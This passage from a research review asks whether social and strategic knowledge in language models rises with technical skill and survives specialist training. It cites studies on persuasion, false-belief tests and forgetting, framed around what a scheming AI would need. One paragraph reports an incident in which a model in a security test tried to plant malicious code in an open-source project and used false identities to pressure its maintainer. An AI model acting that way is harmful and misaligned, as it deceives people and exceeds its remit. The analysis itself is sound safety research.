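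Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, followed the template more closely. They tested 35 base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters and computed a first component from general benchmarks, which explained 62% of the variance. They then compared each model's score on this component with its error in predicting answers to the World Values Survey, choices in psychology experiments, and Americans' answers when surveyed again years later.

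The next table shows correlations with single benchmarks from both studies. Ziems and colleagues measured error, so their published correlations are negative, and the table reverses their signs.

| Study | Social measure | Benchmark | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Answers of groups | MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 8 | 0.94 |
| Hu and colleagues | Answers of groups | GPQA Diamond (science) | 8 | 0.86 |
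| Hu and colleagues | Answers of groups | Competition mathematics | 8 | 0.48 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Canadian survey answers | Winograd (everyday common sense) | 35 | 0.78 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Canadian survey answers | HumanEval (programming) | 35 | 0.38 |
| Ziems and colleagues | Choices in one learning experiment | MMLU (general knowledge) | 35 | 0.80 |

In both studies, skill at predicting people correlates much more strongly with broad knowledge than with mathematics or programming. A general capability score can therefore make the link between social and technical competence look stronger than it is, because part of the score measures knowledge of ordinary life. This pattern is only suggestive. With eight models, an observed correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9, a range that includes the figure for science. The programming result comes from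 more models, but its range is still about 0.05 to 0.6.

The strength of the relationship also depended on whose answers the models had to predict. The general component explained 60% of the variation in error for Canada, 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues counted how often each region's ten largest cities appeared in a sample of web text. Prediction followed general capability more closely for regions whose cities appeared more often, with a rank correlation of 0.8. A model's general ability seems to help it predict a population mainly when the training text contains enough about that population. This fits the idea that the two kinds of competence occur together because one collection of text contains both.

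In the psychology experiments, general capability explained 63% of the variation in one learning experiment and none in another, which compared people with amnesia to people without it. Ziems and colleagues could not predict from an experiment's type whether its results would follow capability. Their result for the long-running American survey needs caution. They report that the general component explained 60% of the variation in error, but that the strongest correlation with any single benchmark was 0.43. These figures cannot both be right if they come from the same models, because a component that captures 62% of the variance in benchmark scores could then explain at most 30% of the variation in error.

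In a separate experiment in the same paper, Ziems and colleagues removed the influence of developers' choices by evaluating 85 models that shared one architecture and one collection of web text but differed in size and training compute. Error fell steadily on all three kinds of prediction as compute increased over a hundredfold range. Compute explained 97% of the variation in error for the psychology experiments, 88% for the long-running survey and 85% for opinions. Nobody had trained these models specifically to predict people, so social prediction at this level doesn't need the separate effort that the contingent explanation describes. The experiment cannot show whether purely technical training would have had the same effect, because the models were trained on general text.

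Some kinds of social prediction did not improve reliably with scale. Ziems and colleagues chose five psychology experiments with weak results and trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters directly on the data. Even after this training, the largest models showed no statistically significant improvement over the smallest in four of the five. One of the four concerned attitudes to risk, which vary from one session to the next even in the same person.

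Hu and colleagues found that even the best models were very bad at predicting how people rate themselves on a questionnaire about Machiavellianism, and often did worse than a guess split evenly across the answers. They think the likely cause is training that discourages models from expressing such attitudes. A schemer would need this knowledge of other schemers, but the low score may reflect trained reluctance rather than ignorance. Models also predicted people's stated opinions better than their choices, though planning depends more on what people do. Both studies used fixed options and people who had no reason to mislead anyone, so they test only part of strategic knowledge.

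### Tests with no direct comparison

Many studies report social results for models of different strength but don't compare them with technical scores. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, ran a false-belief test on 41 open-weight models from five families. In each of 192 short passages modelled on the Sally-Anne story, one character either watches another move an object or is away when it is moved. The passage stops mid-sentence, for example at "John looks for the book in the", and the researchers checked whether the model gave a higher probability to the object's old location or its new one as the next word.

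The models averaged 56.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The best reached 74.5%, while 613 people averaged 82.7%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Neither the amount of training text nor training to follow instructions made a significant difference after accounting for size.

Trott and colleagues set out five research questions, none of which compares false-belief scores with scores in mathematics, science or code. Technical scores usually rise with model size too, so a positive correlation is likely in this sample, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of size. The correlation would also be far from perfect. Size, training text and instruction training together explained 44% of the variation in false-belief accuracy, and the best model had 13 billion parameters, less than half as many as the largest. These models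 are small by current standards, and having them predict the next word is a minimal way to test what they know.

Persuasion may follow a different pattern. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a large set of experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg, tested whether bigger models are more persuasive, along with eight prompting strategies and three training methods designed to increase persuasiveness. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), the main factor was the number of facts in a model's replies, rather than the model's scale or its use of personal information about the listener. Ziems and colleagues also cite 2025 research by Hackenburg and others as finding sharply diminishing returns to scale.

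If persuasiveness levels off once a model can write fluently and recall enough facts, capable models will differ greatly in mathematics but little in persuasiveness. The correlation between the two skills would then be low even though every one of these models had both, so a low correlation should not reassure someone worried about the skills occurring together.

A high correlation between technical and social scores can also mislead, because it may only reflect the gap between older and newer models. In the question-and-answer version of the belief test by Slater and colleagues, the two older models nearly always failed and the four newer ones usually succeeded. Almost any benchmark that separates the old models from the new would correlate with those scores at close to 1. But the four newer models differed widely when they had to act on beliefs, and we would have to compare them with each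 other to find out whether the technically stronger ones acted better.

The coordination game by Rocca and colleagues covers 14 models, and the AwarenessBench questions about a model's own situation cover 18, which makes them somewhat better suited to this check. A researcher could take capability scores for the same models and carry out the last step of the 2024 template without running new social tests.

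### Both kinds of competence in the strongest models

A single model that does well on both social and technical tasks is enough to show that the two abilities can coexist. The evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence on whether social scores rise with technical scores.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the first three of four experiments, people rated their agreement with a policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes. The table shows how many points the human persuaders moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation about something else, and how much further AI moved it.

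| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the topics. The AI persuaders across these experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main text doesn't give a correlation between the models' persuasiveness and their technical scores, and six models would be too few to estimate one precisely.

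In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence. Claude Opus 4.6, the only model in this experiment, increased it by 21.3 pence.

Speed and volume account for much of the advantage. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Persuasion closely tracked the number of checkable claims in a conversation, more so than the number of accurate claims. The models may therefore have won mostly by supplying more material than any person could type, and less by reading the listener. Even so, a model that ties with world-class debaters at their own pace has useful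 persuasive skill.

The AI's influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later, and its effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The participants were willing, paid and had no plans of their own to defend, so the experiments did not test bargaining or long-term manoeuvring.

Claude Opus 4.6 also has documented technical skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic in which Opus 4.6 found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them genuine. It was much weaker at turning bugs into working attacks, succeeding twice in several hundred attempts. The same model was therefore better than professional fundraisers at getting strangers to give money by text and could also find real faults in heavily inspected software.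 Both skills were strong enough to be useful, though neither was at the highest level.

The most impressive technical results come from newer models. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists, on topics from black holes to the flow of fluid over a plate. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but no single physicist has the background to attempt more than a fraction of them. The answers are numbers that are hard to guess. With access to the web, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 27 and GLM 5.3 21. Several of Astra's answers looked wrong until the experts found mistakes in their own solutions.

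In mathematics, AI agents have gone further and solved important open problems. Chandra and colleagues cite the "dying percolation conjecture" and the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI released a solution in September 2026. They do not say which models found the proofs, so we can't link these results to any model in the persuasion experiments. Those experiments didn't include any of the five models in the physics test. It would be surprising if Claude Opus 5.5 had lost the persuasive skill of Opus 4.6, but that is an inference from the earlier release. The five physics models would be good candidates for a direct comparison of technical and persuasive skill because their technical scores vary so widely.

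Chandra and colleagues also report that, in their experience, current agents have poor taste in problems, concentrate on details that physicists find uninteresting, and rarely switch to a simpler related question when the original proves too hard. They say they cannot quantify this impression. It is relevant to Bensinger's argument that original research is itself strategic. If the impression is right, agents are so far better at calculating than at judging which problems to pursue, although the same developers' models are already persuasive.

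Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives some evidence on whether skills spread without dedicated training. Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its security skills and that these skills followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The model produced 181 working attacks from a set of known Firefox flaws, compared with two for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen security benchmarks as an outside check on the company's claims and concluded that the model was a major advance in exploiting flaws.

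Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so the claim about training depends on Anthropic's own account. If the claim is correct, progress in programming carried over to security, which supports the deep explanation within technical work. But the two fields are closely related, since a model that understands a program well enough to repair it already has some of the understanding needed to break it. Understanding people is much less closely related to programming, and the account gives no evidence that better code training improved social skill.

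In July 2026, during an AISI test of computer-security skills, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters against misuse, the maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

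Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and it used both technical and social knowledge to pursue one goal. The social part of the attempt failed, so the episode is better evidence that a single model will combine the two than that its strategic skill was high. AISI also could not establish when the model understood that its actions were affecting real people.

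## Measuring what coding and mathematics specialists retain

Domain specialists, which are models trained mainly or additionally for one field, give a more direct test of whether the two kinds of competence can be separated. Developers make most of them by taking a general model, which already has some knowledge of people and institutions, and training it further on mathematics, code or medicine. This would be an easy way to make a technical model with little strategic competence if the further training removed that knowledge, but a specialist that keeps it still has both kinds of competence.

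### Comparing a specialist with its starting checkpoint

A fair audit compares the specialist with its starting checkpoint, the saved copy of the general model from which the extra training began. Both models then have the same size and early training.

The audit also has to look at individual questions. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions about institutions correctly both before and after code training. It may have got the same 70 right each time, or lost 15 and gained 15 others. To distinguish these cases, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count two kinds of change. Forgetting (F) is the share of all questions that the model answered correctly before a training stage and wrongly after it. Backward transfer (BT) is the share that went from wrong to right. The fall in average accuracy is F − BT, so average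 accuracy can stay the same even when both are large.

Pairing the answers also makes the estimate more precise. If 15% of the answers change on a 600-question test, the 95% margin of error on the change in accuracy is about 3 percentage points. If two models that score around 60% were tested on different sets of 600 questions, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test, some changes are just luck. A model can guess correctly the first time and wrongly the second without having forgotten anything. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. With four options, every lucky guess then comes with three unlucky ones on average. If accuracy is a, the share of questions answered correctly by luck is

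x = (1 − a) / (k − 1)

and the share the model knew is a − x, or (ka − 1) / (k − 1). The share of questions that should go from right to wrong by chance is

F_chance = (1 − a_before) / (k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and adjusted forgetting is F − F_chance, or zero if that is negative. The chance term for backward transfer works out to the same number.

In the paper's example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on a test with four options, and 10% of the questions go from right to wrong. Before training, the model got 20% wrong, so it should have got 20/3 = 6.7% right by luck. After training, it gets 30% wrong. Chance should therefore account for 0.067 × 0.30 = 2% of the questions going from right to wrong, which leaves adjusted forgetting of 8%. The paper gives "about 6%", which doesn't follow from its formulas. That figure may come from multiplying the two error rates without dividing by three, which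 gives 6%.

The estimate of what the model knew falls further, from 73.3% to 60%. This 13.3-point drop is larger than the 8% because a model that has lost an answer still guesses it correctly a quarter of the time. Anyone measuring how much a specialist retains should look at the known share before and after, as well as the forgetting figure.

The correction is also too small when a model guesses on the same questions both times. A model that scores 60% on four-option questions and doesn't change between tests guesses on 53.3% of them. If it guesses afresh each time, 10% of all questions will go from right to wrong. The formula gives only 5.3%, because it applies the overall error rate of 40% to questions on which the real error rate is 75%. The unchanged model would then show 4.7% forgetting and the same amount of backward transfer.

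Real models guess less randomly than that. Harmon and colleagues believe that training barely altered INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model in their study, but it still showed forgetting of 1.3% and backward transfer of 1.4%. They also counted the changes again using only questions on which two runs of the model agreed, and found the same trends. Forgetting of a few percent may still be mostly noise, especially in weaker models, which guess more often.

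### What the Qwen specialists kept

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* tests nearly 30 combinations of model and training on 12 public benchmarks. The 2026 version adds six sets of mathematics problems with written answers and classifies adjusted forgetting as low below 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above 20%. For models without instruction training, the prompt included a few worked examples to show the answer format. The team ran every test at least three times.

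The clearest specialists are Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math. Alibaba made both from general Qwen2.5 models by continued pretraining on very large collections of code or mathematical text. Two of the study's nine groups of questions come closest to strategic knowledge:

- The "language" group contains Social IQa, the test of everyday social situations, along with six other tasks on sarcasm, ambiguous pronouns, humorous names, word order, translation errors and likely continuations of a scene.
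- The "liberal arts" group contains 19 subjects from the MMLU exam, including psychology, sociology, security studies, US foreign policy, public relations, law and government.

The next table gives the estimated share of questions each model could answer before and after specialisation, corrected for guessing, followed by adjusted forgetting and backward transfer. All figures are percentages.

| Specialist | Language, known before → after | F / BT | Liberal arts, known before → after | F / BT |
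|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder 3B | 31.0 → 36.4 | 5.9 / 8.9 | 65.3 → 59.2 | 6.4 / 2.0 |
| Coder 7B | 45.1 → 43.2 | 8.4 / 7.6 | 74.2 → 67.6 | 7.0 / 2.2 |
| Coder 14B | 59.2 → 52.7 | 8.6 / 5.3 | 78.6 → 74.6 | 5.1 / 2.3 |
| Coder 32B | 60.2 → 59.2 | 7.4 / 7.8 | 81.9 → 77.7 | 5.2 / 2.1 |
| Math 7B | 45.1 → 36.3 | 11.3 / 6.1 | 74.2 → 49.5 | 20.0 / 1.6 |

The coding models kept 91% to 95% of their starting checkpoints' liberal arts knowledge and 89% to 93% of their science and technology knowledge. Code training therefore caused small losses across subjects outside the speciality, not particularly in knowledge of people and institutions. The mathematics model lost much more, but its losses were also spread across both areas. It kept 67% of the liberal arts knowledge and 72% of the science.

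If the general factor came from one deep ability underlying both kinds of competence, code training should have raised scores on social questions. In the language group, the coding models' scores rose at one size, fell at another and barely changed at the other two, which fits the contingent explanation better. But the benchmarks include no programming test, so the study doesn't measure how much technical ability the training added. The liberal arts group is also a poor test of the deep explanation, because it mostly tests factual knowledge.

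The groups are also broad. Social IQa is one of seven tasks in its group, and the published tables don't report it separately. If the seven count equally, a 14-point fall on Social IQa would lower the group's average by only two points. Such a fall is less likely because Harmon and colleagues grouped tasks partly by whether they showed similar trends. They have also released the answers to every question, so anyone could check.

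The group labelled "culture" contains only two tasks, one on whether a sentence about sport is plausible and one on recommending films. Several models in the study did very badly on these tasks after training, but those results are not evidence that the models forgot how people in different societies behave.

Most people use specialist models that have also had instruction training, so the table compares the general and coding versions after that step. It shows the share of questions each version answered correctly.

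| Size | Language, general | Language, coder | Liberal arts, general | Liberal arts, coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 29.8 | 19.2 | 63.3 | 48.4 |
| 7B | 41.4 | 29.4 | 73.0 | 63.3 |
| 14B | 54.0 | 48.0 | 78.9 | 71.6 |
| 32B | 57.0 | 55.2 | 80.9 | 75.6 |

The gap narrows as the models grow, from 15 points to 5 in the liberal arts and from about 11 points to 2 in language. The largest coding assistant scores higher on psychology, law and foreign policy than the general 7B assistant does. Some current specialists have far more than 32 billion parameters, and if the trend continues, they will have lost even less. But four model sizes from one family are weak evidence for this extrapolation.

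The size of the change in a model's parameters during training poorly predicts how much the model forgets. Coder 7B's parameters changed by 87% of their original size, measured by the square root of the sum of squares, yet it kept 91% of its liberal arts knowledge. OpenThinker 7B, a general assistant later trained on worked reasoning, kept 81% after a change of only 1.8%. Code collections as large as Coder 7B's are only loosely filtered and probably contain a lot of ordinary prose, which may have refreshed some of its general knowledge. Harmon and colleagues also tried to recover lost knowledge by averaging a specialist's parameters with those of its starting checkpoint, but this did not reliably help.

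### Results for reasoning training

The same study covers models trained on long worked solutions or with rewards for correct answers. The table shows the share of questions each model could answer before and after this training. The last column gives accuracy on mathematics problems that require the model to write out the answer.

| Model | Language | Liberal arts | Written mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
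| QwQ 32B | 60.2 → 60.6 | 81.9 → 86.1 | 18.7 → 72.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 60.2 → 62.9 | 81.9 → 85.2 | 18.7 → 67.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 39.9 → 42.2 | 64.6 → 65.8 | 3.7 → 52.4 |
| s1.1 32B | 57.0 → 60.4 | 80.9 → 82.4 | 33.4 → 64.3 |
| OpenThinker2 32B | 57.0 → 61.0 | 80.9 → 85.4 | 33.4 → 69.5 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 41.4 → 33.6 | 73.0 → 67.5 | 28.9 → 66.0 |
| Nemotron Code Reasoning 14B | 62.4 → 46.3 | 79.6 → 68.3 | 33.3 → 47.6 |
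| Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 48.3 → 23.3 | 73.0 → 52.8 | 28.9 → 33.4 |
| OpenMath2 8B | 39.9 → 18.1 | 64.6 → 25.5 | 3.7 → 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct 7B | 36.3 → 20.9 | 49.5 → 24.5 | 10.3 → 31.7 |

In the first five rows, mathematics improved by 31 to 54 points while the language group rose by only 0.4 to 4, so large technical gains barely changed results on social and linguistic questions. The four 32-billion-parameter models also did somewhat better in the liberal arts, perhaps because reasoning before answering helps with exam questions of any kind. Four of the ten models (QwQ, the two R1-Distill models and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct) started from checkpoints without instruction training, and Harmon and colleagues think much of the improvement in such cases comes from following instructions better.

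The last four models lost a great deal. Harmon and colleagues attribute this mainly to narrow training data, since models trained on a broad mix of subjects generally forgot less. The amount of data also mattered, as a few passes over a small set, as with s1.1, left almost everything intact, while large sets gave mixed results. The training method made no systematic difference in this study, although *Retaining by Doing* finds that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

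OpenMath2's liberal arts score fell by 39 points, the largest loss in the table. Its known share on multiple-choice mathematics also fell, from 30.5% to 15.0%, even though its accuracy on written mathematics more than quadrupled. Mathematics training is unlikely to have halved the model's knowledge of mathematics. The model probably became worse at taking multiple-choice tests, which would also explain some of its liberal arts loss.

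### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

After training, a model may answer a question wrongly because it has lost the knowledge or because the test no longer brings it out. Harmon and colleagues saw the second problem in coding models. When they asked one who was president of the United States, it replied and then continued with program code that often contained more answers. In other cases, a coding model assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed the variable. Software that looks for a line such as "Answer: B" marks these replies wrong. When the options were numbers, some models trained on code reasoning gave the number instead of the letter.

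Forgetting looked severe when the team gave the Qwen specialists the same bare instructions as a chat assistant, but most of it disappeared when the prompt included a few worked examples in the right format. The team also had a second language model pick out the intended answer from each reply. This made the result for Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, which sometimes produced random text in several languages, less extreme, but left the overall trends unchanged.

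Even the corrected figures probably count some hidden knowledge as lost. Qwen2.5-Math 7B did worse than its general starting checkpoint on mathematics itself, falling from 47.3% to 43.1% on multiple-choice questions and from 12.8% to 10.3% on written problems. The test evidently failed to draw out what the model had learned, so the 25-point drop in the liberal arts probably overstates its loss too. R1-Distill-Qwen 7B started with the same scores as Qwen2.5-Math, and after reasoning training it went from wrong to right on 12.7% of the liberal arts questions. It may have learned some of those answers during that training, but it could have known others already.

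A recovery test can better distinguish the two possibilities. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model learned one task almost perfectly and then trained on a second. Within 150 training steps, its accuracy on the first task fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained it on half of the first task's questions and tested it on the other half. It scored nearly 100% when retrained after those 150 steps, and 96% when retrained after the second task was finished. The retraining did not include the test questions, so the model must have kept most of the answers.

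Much less retraining may be enough. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples, with one to three passes over them, are usually sufficient. Its explanation is that the first few words of a reply largely determine the rest, so training that disturbs how a model begins its answers can make intact knowledge unreachable. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) concludes that accuracy measured at one point in training cannot show whether knowledge is gone or only hidden.

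A single measurement can also mislead because a model's answers keep changing during training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models on mathematics and science problems at eight saved checkpoints. The final model could get wrong between 6.1% and 16% of the questions that the starting model had answered correctly, even though overall scores had improved. Many answers switched back and forth between right and wrong, and on average models answered up to a quarter of a benchmark's questions correctly at some checkpoint but not at the last. An auditor who tests only the final version may therefore record some answers as forgotten even though the model gave them correctly a few hundred steps earlier.

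Risk assessments should count hidden knowledge as retained. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can draw it out by training the model on a hundred examples, and a user without that access can often do nearly as well with a better prompt. An auditor who relies only on a low score on a standard test could conclude that a specialist model is ignorant of people when it just answers awkwardly.

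The recovery test is easier to interpret for facts than for skills. A model cannot learn the functions of one ministry by studying questions about another, but practice on fifty stories about false beliefs may teach it to handle a new one. As a control, the auditor can give the starting checkpoint the same light training and measure how much it improves. If the specialist improves far more, it is probably recovering something it had before.

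### Specialists in medicine and law

Medical and legal specialists show similarly modest general losses. *MeditronFO* (2026) compares medical models with their starting checkpoints by their average score on three general benchmarks, which cover academic knowledge, instruction following and school science. Google's MedGemma 27B scored 1.9 points below the general Gemma 3 model it was built from (95% interval 0.6 to 3.2). Another medical model built from the same Gemma 3 model lost 6.5 points, so the loss depends on the training recipe as well as the subject. Two of the other medical models had higher averages than their starting models, but mostly because of one benchmark, and *MeditronFO* cautions against reading this as a gain in general knowledge.

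Developers often try to keep specialist models from losing general abilities. *Doctor Sun* (2025) describes a biomedical model trained on about 300,000 medical examples and then on another 250,000 examples, 80% of them general, to protect its ability to reason. The diabetes model in *Diabetica* (2024) kept up to 99.6% of its starting score on school arithmetic. Its developers trained only a small set of added parameters and used answers in the original model's own style. A specialist that understands its patients and follows instructions is more useful than one that has only memorised symptoms, so developers have a commercial incentive to avoid the narrow technical systems that Drexler's picture of separate services might suggest.

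Specialisation may also add less expertise than the term suggests. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) found no advantage for biomedical models on unseen medical data, and the larger ones differed less from their general versions. Those models are now old, but a specialist that barely differs from a generalist in its own field will probably also resemble one in its knowledge of people.

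In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) conducted the widest audit of medical and legal training. They trained seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, and compared each with its starting version on 30 benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks by whether they measure what a model can do when prompted well, what it does by default, or how reliably it carries out instructions. This separates knowledge from propensity, which single accuracy scores often mix.

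After legal training, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model's performance across languages fell by 16.4%, while its scores changed by only +0.4% on broad academic knowledge and +0.7% on instruction following. The division is useful because a standard check would have missed this loss. Across the seven models, robustness and default behaviour deteriorated more than factual knowledge. Thede and colleagues found no consistent link between forgetting and model size, unlike the trend in the Qwen coding models. Half of their example answers and 60% of their preference data were general, so the experiment resembles ordinary commercial adaptation more than an attempt to build a narrow expert.

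None of the 30 benchmarks tests theory of mind, persuasion or a model's knowledge of its own situation. The closest are WinoGrande and HellaSwag, which test everyday common sense. A skill that nobody had thought to protect fell by 16.4%, which shows that stable scores on other skills cannot replace testing these abilities directly. A model specialized in law could in principle keep its academic knowledge while getting much worse, or much better, at predicting what an opposing party will do.

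### The missing test of social reasoning

There appear to be almost no direct tests of specialists on social tasks. The closest is Social IQa in the study by Harmon and colleagues, which reports the result only as part of a group average. None of the medical and legal studies includes a theory-of-mind test, and none of the audits covers a chemistry specialist or tests whether a specialist understands its own situation. According to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, research on theory of mind relies more on benchmarks and controlled experiments than on training models for the field. Researchers mostly test social reasoning in general models, while developers of specialists mostly check for general knowledge.

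*MentalArena* (2024) offers a small test of the reverse case, whether training on a human subject weakens a model's logic. It trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B to diagnose and treat mental illness, then gave them 100 questions from each of 21 reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The models did no worse on most tasks and improved on some. The paper suggests that simulating how patients think may have helped with other kinds of thinking. With 100 questions per task, changes of several points could be chance, so the safer conclusion is that the training did no visible harm to logic.

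Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, also provide indirect evidence on why a coding model might keep its ability to reason about other people's beliefs. They examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on false-belief stories and found a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. The same mechanism helps the model when it reads about an out-of-date photograph and when it works out the contents of Python variables.

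A Python program can give a list a second name, so that any change to the list shows up under both names, or it can make a copy, which keeps the old contents when the original changes. Sally's belief about her marble is like the copy. It preserves where the marble was when she left, and a reader has to keep that separate from where the marble is now. Writing code gives a model constant practice at making this kind of distinction.

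If the two tasks share machinery, a developer could not easily remove a model's ability to track false beliefs without damaging its ability to program. That would support the deep explanation for this one skill, and it would be the first reason in this line of evidence to expect that the two abilities are inseparable rather than just present together. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether other parts of the model handle beliefs specifically, and they did not test a coding specialist. Tracking false beliefs is also only a small part of strategic knowledge.

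A suitable experiment would take few resources, since Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and its general starting checkpoint are both public. A researcher could test both on the same few hundred newly written stories, arranged in matched pairs of false and true beliefs. Each model would need worked examples in the prompt, several runs, and a scorer that accepts a correct answer even inside a print statement. If the specialist did worse, a recovery test could follow. The same stories would also work for the mathematics model, whose larger drop in the language group leaves more to explain.

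## Checking what reasoning training does outside mathematics and code

Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning training often raised mathematics scores a lot but hardly changed results on social and linguistic questions. However, they compared finished models whose developers had made many different choices. Experiments that train one starting model in several ways can show which choices matter, and whether purely technical training raises, lowers or doesn't change other abilities.

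### A survey of reasoning models

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on 12 benchmarks. Four of these cover mathematics. Another four, labelled "other reasoning", cover science, code, planning and medical exam questions. The last four, labelled "non-reasoning", are:

- CoQA, which asks a series of questions about a passage.
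- MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time, such as how long a holiday lasts.
- IFEval, which checks whether a reply obeys exact instructions.
- HaluEval, which asks whether a statement contains invented facts.

To measure transfer, the team calculated each benchmark's relative gain, (after − before) / before, and averaged the gains within each group. The transferability index is

TI = 100 × (average gain outside mathematics) / (average gain in mathematics)

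A positive index means that scores outside mathematics rose along with the mathematics scores. On the non-reasoning tasks, all nine models trained by supervised fine-tuning had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six trained by reinforcement learning had a positive index, from 11 to 105, and the sixth had an index of −7.

The comparison is uneven because seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from versions that already followed instructions well, while all six reinforcement-learning models started from base models, whose scores had less room to fall. Qwen2.5-7B scores 80.0 on IFEval with instruction training and 47.4 without it. The fine-tuned s1.1-7B fell from 80.0 to 40.2. The same drop from 47.4 would have left a score of 7.6.

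Two models are also exceptions to the pattern. Training LIMO-32B on just 817 worked solutions raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 16.7 to 56.7 and lowered its IFEval score only from 79.1 to 75.9. DAPO-Qwen-32B, trained by reinforcement learning, made a similar gain in mathematics but fell from 83.8 to 59.8 on IFEval.

### The same model trained in three ways

For a fairer test, Huan and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-14B-Base solely on about 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained two by supervised fine-tuning on correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with long reasoning included for only one of them. They trained the third by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer.

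| Benchmark | Before | Fine-tuned, long reasoning | Fine-tuned, short solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 77.2 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
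| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

The average score on the four non-reasoning tasks fell from 45.7 to 21.1 after training on long reasoning and to 29.0 after training on short solutions, but rose to 53.2 after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement-learning model also changed less internally. On IFEval prompts, its next-token probabilities diverged from the starting model's by 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the model trained on short solutions.

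In one example of a loss, the models had to repeat a request and then write a resignation email. The reinforcement-learning model did both. The model fine-tuned on long reasoning generated thousands of tokens about what the instructions meant, and its published reply breaks off without an email.

Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, used similar models to break reasoning into five skills, including calculation, listing all the cases and recalling facts. Reinforcement learning kept these skills more balanced, but neither kind of mathematics training transferred well to non-reasoning tasks.

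### Problems with the index and the scoring

The transferability index exaggerates changes from a low starting score. The reinforcement-learning model's index for non-reasoning tasks is +29, but it would be about +5 without CoQA. The highest index in the survey, 105, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose CoQA score rose from 0.3 to 1.3, which counts as a gain of 333%. That model's scores for following instructions and for common sense about time both fell slightly.

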